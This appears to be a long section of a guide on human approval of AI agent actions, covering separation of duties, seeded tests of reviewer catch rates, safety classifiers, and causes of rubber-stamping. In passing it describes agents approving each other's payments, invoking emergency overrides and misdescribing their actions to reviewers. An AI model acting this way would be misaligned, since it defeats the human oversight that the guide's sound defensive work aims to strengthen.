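**Reciprocal approvals.** Two engineers who often need each other's approval have a reason to approve quickly and leniently. This pattern can show up in the approval log. In a team of five with randomly assigned reviewers, each engineer should send about a quarter of their requests to each colleague. If two engineers send 80% of their requests to each other and approve nearly all of them within seconds, someone should examine a sample. The cause may be innocent, for example if only those two understand the payment code. NIST suggests rotating dual authorization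 duties to reduce the risk of collusion, although a new reviewer may know less about the request.

**Reassigned requests.** Sandhu describes a supervisor who prepares a voucher while the clerks are away, then finds that no other supervisor can approve it. A clerk returns and takes over responsibility for the preparation so that the first supervisor can approve it. Sandhu considers this a practical necessity. With an agent, the same reassignment could make it easy for people to approve their own requests. A finance manager could tell the agent to make a payment, a clerk could click to adopt the request, and the manager could then approve it. The software should keep the original requester in the record and continue to bar that person from approving. If the clerk needs to take over, the clerk should prepare a new request from the invoice.

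**Agents on both sides.** A finance manager may ask an agent to clear the approval queue. The clerk's agent then requests payments and the manager's agent approves them, but the log shows two people. The passkey check described earlier can prevent this if the manager's agent can't use the passkey.

**Emergency overrides.** If the website goes down at 2 a.m. and the only other approver is asleep, waiting for a second person may do more harm than skipping the check. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Its catalogue of controls also includes an audited override, which only certain roles can use under conditions the organisation defines in advance. Emergency accounts can bypass the normal authorisation process, so another control disables them automatically after a set time.

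An agent shouldn't be able to invoke the override, since it might treat any delay as an emergency. The next day, somebody other than the person who used the override should review what happened. The company should also count the overrides. If they rise from one a quarter to three a week, staff are using the override to avoid the normal process, and the company may need more approvers.

Administrators of the approval system need the same scrutiny. Someone who can add approvers could create a second account and use it to approve their own request. Changes to the list of approvers should therefore need another person's approval.

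### What a very small team can do

In a company of two, each person can approve the other's requests. This protects against a stolen account and some mistakes, as long as they don't share a login. Because the approvals are reciprocal, an outside bookkeeper could review a sample of payments each month and compare the bank statement with the invoices. If one partner is on holiday, large payments can wait, or the absent partner can approve them on a phone with a passkey.

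A person who works alone can't separate duties, even by approving each request twice, but they can still separate privileges. If the agent runs on a laptop and the payment needs a passkey on a phone, a thief who controls the laptop can't release the money, and the agent can't approve its own payments. The owner controls both devices, so this doesn't protect against the owner's own mistakes.

Other safeguards can take over part of a colleague's role:

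- The bank can enforce a daily limit that the agent can't change.
- A one-day delay on payments to new accounts gives the owner time to reconsider.
- A phone call to the supplier, on a number from an old invoice, brings in someone who knows whether the bank details are right.
- An accountant can review the payments afterwards, while there may still be time to correct an error.

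## Measuring how often reviewers catch a harmful request

A company with an approval log can easily count how many requests its reviewers approve, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they read them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. That may well be true, but a reviewer who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if 97% of them were harmless.

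### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 requests and approve 970 of them:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges every request correctly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Refuses whatever looks unfamiliar | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

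In the approval log, all three look equally strict. To tell them apart, the company has to know which requests were harmful.

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code at 93%, four points lower than in August. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or new standing permissions may have changed which commands still needed approval.

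Approval rates can still help identify which reviewers' decisions to check. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. It says only that a low rejection rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. If one manager refuses nothing while colleagues who handle similar requests refuse 6%, somebody should examine a sample of that manager's approvals.

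Asking reviewers how careful they are doesn't show how often they catch harmful requests either, because they can't report the ones they failed to notice. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A team's good record in code review is therefore poor evidence that it checks an agent's actions carefully before approving them.

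A seeded request avoids these problems because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the results of a seeded test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command couldn't cause damage.

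Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and did equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those:

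| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%, and the person alone caught 13.6%.

The people also did worse on the commands that the classifier let through. They refused 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise as harmful too, and this kind of correlation reduces the protection that any second reviewer adds.

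A person behind a classifier might add much more than 0.6 percentage points if they had a short list to review and time to phone the supplier. The testers had to deal with a whole stream of prompts and judge them from the session alone.

The result also helps interpret the 97% approval rate. Suppose ordinary users catch 13.6% of harmful commands, as the testers did, and never refuse a harmless one. Then 22% of all commands would have to be harmful to produce a 3% refusal rate (0.03 ÷ 0.136 = 0.22). That is hardly plausible, so most refusals in everyday use probably happen for other reasons, such as the user wanting the work done differently.

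### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance alone can't explain the low rate. The larger uncertainty is whether other reviewers would perform similarly on other requests.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the result to explain a change to that product. Its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously harmful they were. It also doesn't give the number of different commands. If the 1,053 testers saw only ten, the classifier's 116 misses might come from one or two commands that it always allowed, and its 89% catch rate would be much less certain than if each tester had seen a different command.

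The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. That probably made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers. This matters less than usual because people who refused so few dangerous commands can't have been refusing everything.

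Part of the drop from 17% to 5% could reflect who was still reviewing after 50 prompts, rather than a decline in anyone's attention. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Testing the same people early and late would separate the two explanations, although anyone who noticed the early test might be on guard for the later one.

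The study covers one type of request, a clearly dangerous command from a programming agent, so a company can't use its catch rate to estimate how often reviewers would catch a fraudulent change of bank details. Such a change looks ordinary on the screen. A reviewer who only reads the request may catch it even less often than the testers caught the dangerous command, while one who follows a rule to phone the supplier may catch it far more often.

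Even an automatic reviewer's catch rate varies with the test. Anthropic's classifier caught 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 83% of the real cases of overreach described earlier. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

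### Why other tests found higher catch rates

Reviewers did much better in a browser game by Alex Wauters. As scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* explains, the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from a programming agent. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Miss rates differed considerably between categories:

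| Type of threat | Miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed harmful code when it was hidden behind the name of a routine project script. The agent's history above the prompt showed what the script would do, but players still missed 52.5% of these threats, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code. A test that included only obviously destructive commands would greatly overstate how often reviewers catch harmful requests.

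Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked a change to an internal software source 59% of the time, the deletion of old build files 45% of the time, and a command to free a network port 43% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking every command, so a perfect catch rate doesn't show that a reviewer can tell harmful requests from safe ones.

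About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. In Anthropic's study, one dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones, and nobody had told the testers to expect it. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because people search harder when they expect to find something. But the tests also differed in their commands, participants and whether there was a score, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from expectation alone.

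The game has weaknesses as a source of data. It drew on only 37 threats, and anyone who played several times could learn them. Some people sent in invented scores without playing. Before looking for signs of fatigue, Wauters removed players who blocked everything. The remaining players improved over the first few commands and got worse towards the end, but the clock running out could also have caused that decline.

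In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant doing everyday tasks. The assistant took 18 actions over a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their catch rate depended heavily on the action. 12% refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

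| | Anthropic's testers | Wauters's players | Yan's participants who decided every action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 1,053 people | More than 40,000 plays | 34 people |
| Requests to refuse | One per session | About 34% | 7 of 18 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 66% | 59.6% |
| False refusals | Not reported | 43% to 59% for the three examples above | 5.9% |

Yan's results also show how much a catch rate depends on what counts as harmful. Phoning the airport went beyond the assigned task, but a traveller might be glad of it. Similarly, players of the game disagreed about a command that reads a personal settings file, where only some developers keep passwords. A tester who counts approvals like these as misses is measuring disagreement about the rules rather than inattention.

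A seeded test can also compare two ways of asking for approval. Yan had 35 other participants set their own standing rules before the day began. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive activity than the people who decided on everything. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. People in all groups still reported a high degree of control. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone.

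### Single actions and plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of single actions but 39% of Claude's plans, according to Anthropic. Perhaps they read the plans more closely. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, comes before the agent has done much, and interrupts the user only once.

But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer may prefer another design, want a smaller change or notice that Claude misunderstood the task. Such corrections are common. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of programming agents in real use, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, though they interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Much of the 39% may be the same kind of correction. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands, in which case people would refuse them more often even if they read both equally carefully.

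To test whether reviewers catch a harmful action more often in a plan or in a separate prompt, a tester could randomly give half of them a plan that includes the action as one step and the other half a prompt for that action alone. If reviewers of the plan refused more often, specifically because of that step, they would have reviewed it more effectively. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument, so the step would have to contain the same detail as the prompt.

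### Setting up a test

A suitable test for the accounts department would be to send the finance manager a fake request to change a real supplier's bank details. The company has to arrange several things before sending it.

Someone with authority over the payment process should approve the test in writing, and the company should check what employment and privacy law requires. It's fair to tell reviewers that tests will happen during the year, without giving dates. This may make them a little more watchful, but secret tests could damage their trust in the approval process. The company should use the results to improve that process, not to punish individuals, because a manager who expects a reprimand for one miss has a reason to refuse every doubtful request.

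The seeded request must be harmless even if everybody approves it. Anthropic achieved this by changing only the text on the approval prompt. That method doesn't suit a system that builds the screen from the same record the manager signs, because the test would have to break the link between them. Instead, the payment system can keep a list of test requests and refuse to carry them out, even if the approval is valid. The tester should first approve one and confirm that no money moves and no supplier record changes.

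The reviewer's reaction to a test can cause harm too. A careful manager will phone the supplier, which may conclude that someone has hacked its email. The company should warn its contact at the supplier beforehand and tell the manager about the test right after the decision, before anyone alerts the bank or the police.

Real incidents and near misses are the best source of harmful test requests. The set should include several types of harm, and the company should report a catch rate for each. Two people should independently agree that each request is harmful and that a reviewer could discover this with the information and time available. The requests should contain no clues that they are tests, such as an unusual reference number or a sender who appears only in tests.

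The test also needs harmless requests that look suspicious. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers, used 11 of these near misses, including a large amount that the user had really requested and a legitimate message in an urgent tone. In the accounts department, a near miss could be a supplier's genuine change of bank, which the supplier will confirm by phone. Refusals of ordinary requests also count towards the false refusal rate if someone checks them and finds them unjustified.

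Test requests should be rare and arrive at random times, including late in a busy day. If one request in three is fake, the company will measure how well its managers spot Wauters's tests rather than how often they catch a real harmful request.

Some requests should stay out of training and appear only in tests. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, helped Anthropic strengthen its classifier, Apollo shared one set of attacks and withheld another. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, so it had learned something more general than the shared examples. People can memorise examples too, so a manager who has practised on one supplier's fake invoice may recognise that invoice without getting any better at spotting fraud.

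### What to record

The catch rate should be read together with the false refusal rate. Suppose a manager catches 75% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. The company's short list has 20 requests a day, or 2,000 over 100 days, of which 18 are harmful. In that time the manager would stop 13 or 14 harmful requests and refuse about 99 harmless ones, roughly seven for every catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a delayed payment does. If delays strain relations with suppliers, the company may have to make checking easier before it asks the manager to be more cautious.

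Decision time should run from when the request appears on the screen to when the reviewer clicks. A short time is more informative when the company knows how long a proper check takes. If phoning the supplier takes at least two minutes, a manager who approves new bank details after ten seconds hasn't phoned, unless the call came before the request. The phone log is better evidence of a call than a long decision time, because the manager may have gone to lunch with the request open.

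*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends measuring the quality of the intervention, the reviewer's mental effort and the outcome of any recovery. A manager who refuses a fraudulent payment but tells nobody leaves the fraudster free to try again. The tester should note whether the manager reported the request, whether the agent sent an amended one, and whether another reviewer approved the new version.

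### How many requests are enough

Suppose a company sends its reviewers 30 harmful requests and they catch 24. The measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. Its lower end is the true rate at which reviewers would catch 24 or more only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which they would catch 24 or fewer equally rarely.

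A perfect score also leaves the miss rate uncertain. Reviewers who miss 10% of harmful requests have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30, so a miss rate close to 10% is possible after 30 catches out of 30. As a rule of thumb, after *n* catches and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Harmful requests in the test | 95% interval if reviewers catch 80% | Highest plausible miss rate if reviewers catch all |
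| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 26% |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 10% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 1% |

The last column gives the miss rate at which reviewers would still get a perfect score 5% of the time.

These figures assume that the results are independent. Ten requests to each of three managers provide less information than one request to each of 30, because a careless manager may miss most of the ten. For the same reason, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which reports an experiment with approval screens, doesn't treat its 80 participants' 960 decisions as independent. A standard way to approximate the equivalent number of independent requests is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of requests per person and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same person. With ten requests each and a correlation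 of 0.2, the 30 requests provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

Detecting an improvement takes more data than many companies can collect. Suppose a company redesigns its approval screen and hopes to raise the catch rate from 20% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 80 harmful requests with the old screen and another 80 with the new one.

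A precise catch rate requires many tests, but tests need to stay rare. For a manager who handles 20 requests a day, or about 100 a week, one seeded request a week keeps tests near 1% of the total, but reaching 30 tests takes more than half a year. Ten managers tested at the same rate could reach 30 in three weeks. A company with a single approver will probably never get a precise catch rate. A few tests can still reveal a clear problem, such as a manager who approves three fake bank accounts out of three.

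### Testing the identity and separation rules

A reviewer may catch a fraud one day and miss the same fraud on another, but software should reject an expired approval every time. Tests of the software's rules therefore don't need a large sample, because even one payment that gets through against the rules is a fault to fix.

The company can run these tests with a $1 payment between two of its own accounts, or in a copy of the system with the same settings:

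| Attempt | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
| The clerk asks the agent for the payment, then tries to approve it | Refused, because the clerk is the requester |
| The manager asks the agent for the payment, a clerk takes over the request, and the manager tries to approve it | Refused, because the manager is the original requester |
| The tester presents a valid approval one minute after it expires | Refused |
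| The tester presents a used approval again | Refused, with no second payment |
| Two copies of one unused approval arrive at the same moment | One payment |
| The tester changes one digit of the account number after approval | Refused |
| Someone who lost approval rights that morning tries to approve | Refused |
| The right manager approves, and the approval arrives in time | Paid |

The valid payment in the last row has to succeed, because a system that had stopped working altogether would still pass most of the other tests.

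It's more useful to try every route an approval can take to the payment system, including the phone app, the programming interface and the backup server, than to repeat an attempt 30 times by the same route, which adds little. The web page may hide the "Approve" button from the clerk while the server behind it accepts the clerk's approval from another program. The backup server's clock may run two minutes slow and let an expired approval through.

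The tester should also check the log after each attempt. If the system refuses a self-approval without recording it, a clerk can keep trying every week until it works without anyone noticing. The company should rerun all the tests whenever it updates the approval software, changes the list of approvers or connects a new agent.

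## Why reviewers approve without checking

A seeded test can show that a finance manager approved a fraudulent change of bank details, but not why. The manager may have trusted the agent, or stopped expecting fraud after two years without any. The screen may have left out the old account number, or 200 other requests may have been waiting. The reason matters because the fixes differ. For example, a course on supplier fraud won't help a manager whose screen doesn't show the old account number.

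### Automation bias

Research on automation bias, much of it from aviation, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as a duplicate invoice, because the automated system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite contradictory evidence. For example, a manager might approve a new bank account because the agent wrongly labelled it "verified".

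In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help, as Aviation Today (2000) reported. Eighty students operated a basic flight simulator, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, each student faced 100 events; the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

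| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses overall | 89 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The aid helped on average, but when it failed to announce an event, the students without it did far better than those who had it. That case is the relevant one for approvals, because a company adds an approval step for the occasions when the agent is wrong.

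The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people put in less effort when they share a job, even with a machine. But the students faced little consequence for mistakes in a laboratory and had to steer throughout, so the error rates may not apply to a manager at a desk.

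Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. So a manager may sincerely remember comparing the account numbers without having done it.

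In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and explained both problems mainly in terms of attention. People monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Most reviewers have such competing tasks, since approving requests is rarely their main job.

### Wrong advice to trained professionals

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI would still follow its mistakes. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors first completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors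 into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

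The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune. Every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped.

Experience partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. When a company gives its accounts agent more freedom after three months of correct payments, the manager has also learned to trust the agent during those months.

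Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians first answer questions about skin disease on their own. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

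Citations made a large difference when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so part of the difference may arise because physicians already inclined to agree read citations more generously. Either way, the result is worrying for the supplier payment, because the agent can attach the fraudster's email announcing the new account, and that email does support the request.

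### Rare targets and the threshold for refusing

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect. Their targets are very rare. In North American breast screening, for example, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

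Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose a number *x* represents how suspicious a request seems to the reviewer. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for harmless requests and at *d′* for harmful ones. The larger *d′* is, the more easily the reviewer can tell the two kinds apart. The reviewer refuses a request when *x* exceeds a threshold *c*.

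Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful one, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is worthwhile when the expected cost of approving is higher:

*p* × *M* × (height of the harmful curve at *x*) > (1 − *p*) × *R* × (height of the harmless curve at *x*)

For these two curves, the logarithm of the ratio of their heights at *x* is *d′x* − *d′*²/2. Setting the two sides equal and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

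*c* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*R*/*M*)]

The threshold rises as harmful requests become rarer. This table assumes that *d′* is 2 and that both mistakes cost the same:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Best threshold | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.8 | 0.3% | Almost 0% |

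The reviewer is equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in every row. If only one request in 2,000 is harmful, and approving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by approving nearly everything.

Suppose missing the fraud costs the company $48,000, while refusing a genuine payment costs it $50 for a phone call and a short delay. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, the best threshold is about 1.4, which gives a catch rate of 74% and a false refusal rate of 9%. For each harmful request, the reviewer makes about 170 unnecessary calls, which cost roughly $8,600, and prevents an average loss of $35,000. The company should want all those calls, but the manager who has to make them may not think they are worth making.

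People don't calculate thresholds like this, and the figures depend on the invented value of *d′*. The theory also assumes that the reviewer has looked at the evidence, but people may stop searching too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that rare targets lead searchers to inspect less of an image before deciding that it contains nothing. In eye-tracking studies, radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another possibility, that people get so used to pressing "nothing here" that they press it before they have finished deciding.

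These possibilities call for different fixes. A manager who sees the new account number and thinks it is probably fine has a high threshold. One who reads the supplier's name and the amount but never reaches the account number stopped searching too early.

Reading a payment request differs from searching an X-ray, so the 30% miss rate doesn't apply to it. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, which fits the gap between Wauters's players and Anthropic's testers.

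### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. It can make a reviewer ignore a prompt without first judging how likely harm is. Habituation could explain why the catch rate fell during Anthropic's sessions, but so could tiredness or a difference between testers.

Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested the effect of familiar dialogs in *Trained to Accept?* (2010). They showed a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and randomly varied its wording and buttons. Users accepted more often when the dialog looked like the licence agreements shown during software installation. They accepted less often when the wording was polite or the buttons presented a real choice. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to click "accept" on anything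 similar.

The experiment randomised the appearance of the dialog, not people's past exposure, so it supports the explanation without proving it. It is still valuable because it was large and studied people who were using their own computers and cared enough about privacy to install a special tool.

An approval prompt can train its users in the same way. If the $90 courier bill and the $48,000 payment appear in the same box with the same green button, approving courier bills gets the manager used to approving the payment without checking it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them from the start.

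### Requests that don't show the danger

Sometimes a reviewer approves a harmful action because the request gives no sign of harm. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of misused files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. Of these, 31 involved an uninformative prompt and 80 involved auto-approval, as mentioned earlier, with some overlap.

One of their examples is "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation, but its effect depends on the contents of a file, as with the month-end script. In another, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense shell script of several chained commands but not the one-line change to the file. It also includes an option to stop asking about the editing command in future.

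A developer may read such a prompt three times and still not know what it will do. Practitioners seem to respond by taking shortcuts. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 respondents said they skim requests and 20.6% approve by default. Others focus on one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the file name and 25.2% the command or title. These habits work well when the danger is in the file name, but not when it's inside the script.

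About three quarters of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected requests. But a request can look expected because the agent has misdescribed it. One interviewee approved an action reasonably expecting one thing, and the agent then did another. Of the 115 people who answered the general questions, 62.6% doubted whether agents do what they claim.

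All of this is self-reported by volunteers, some of whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts, so actual habits may be worse. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers also approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a bare prompt, and fewer as the screen showed more information.

Time pressure makes the shortcuts more tempting. People adopt agents to save time, and each check uses up some of the time saved. One interviewee said careful review "defeats the point of being faster" if it means clicking something every ten seconds.

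### Quotas, blame and institutional rubber-stamping

An organisation can also make careful review impossible and then record the result as human approval. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at the US health insurer Cigna compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 at a time.

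Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

The doctors at Cigna were refusing claims, but they did so by approving what the software proposed. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or the full working time of more than 70 doctors for two months. Telling the existing doctors to be more careful couldn't have given them enough time. The same calculation is useful for any approval queue. A manager with 200 requests in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each, but calling a supplier to check one may take ten minutes.

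From 2014, a computer in Poland's labour offices used personal data and interview answers to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff met each person face to face and could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

Like any approval rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully the clerks checked. The clerks reportedly said they left results unchanged because they lacked the time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a result, and believed that the computer was objective. Only the last reason is automation bias. A clerk who was sure that the computer had made a mistake could still have left the profile alone out of fear.

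The threshold formula shows how much blame matters. A reviewer is likely to weigh the consequences for themselves, which differ from those for the company. If the finance manager refuses a genuine payment, the supplier complains the same afternoon and the manager has to explain. If the manager approves a fraudulent one, months may pass before anyone notices, and the manager can point out that the agent recommended it and the clerk requested it. Suppose a miss feels only ten times as bad to the manager as a false refusal, although it costs the company 960 times as much. With one harmful request in 2,000 and *d′* at 2, the catch rate at the manager's best threshold falls from 74% to 5%.

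A quota also encourages managers to approve without checking. If the company measures them by how many requests they clear, a phone call to check one request leaves less time to clear others, and a quick approval counts in their favour whether or not it was right.

Evidence is mixed on whether making reviewers more accountable gets them to check more carefully. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, and it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. A warning in the manager's contract probably won't make the manager feel accountable, particularly if the same contract sets a target of 200 requests a day.

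### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to know enough about the work to recognise a mistake, and they may lose that knowledge when an agent does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. To take over, the operator needs skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, which is hard to keep when nothing needs attention. As the automation improves, the operator gets less practice and the cases that still require taking over are harder.

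Bainbridge also saw that the problem could go unnoticed with the first generation of operators, because they had learned the job by hand. A finance manager who spent ten years processing invoices knows that a certain supplier never writes on Sundays, but a successor who has only approved an agent's requests might not know this.

Medicine provides some direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to detect growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

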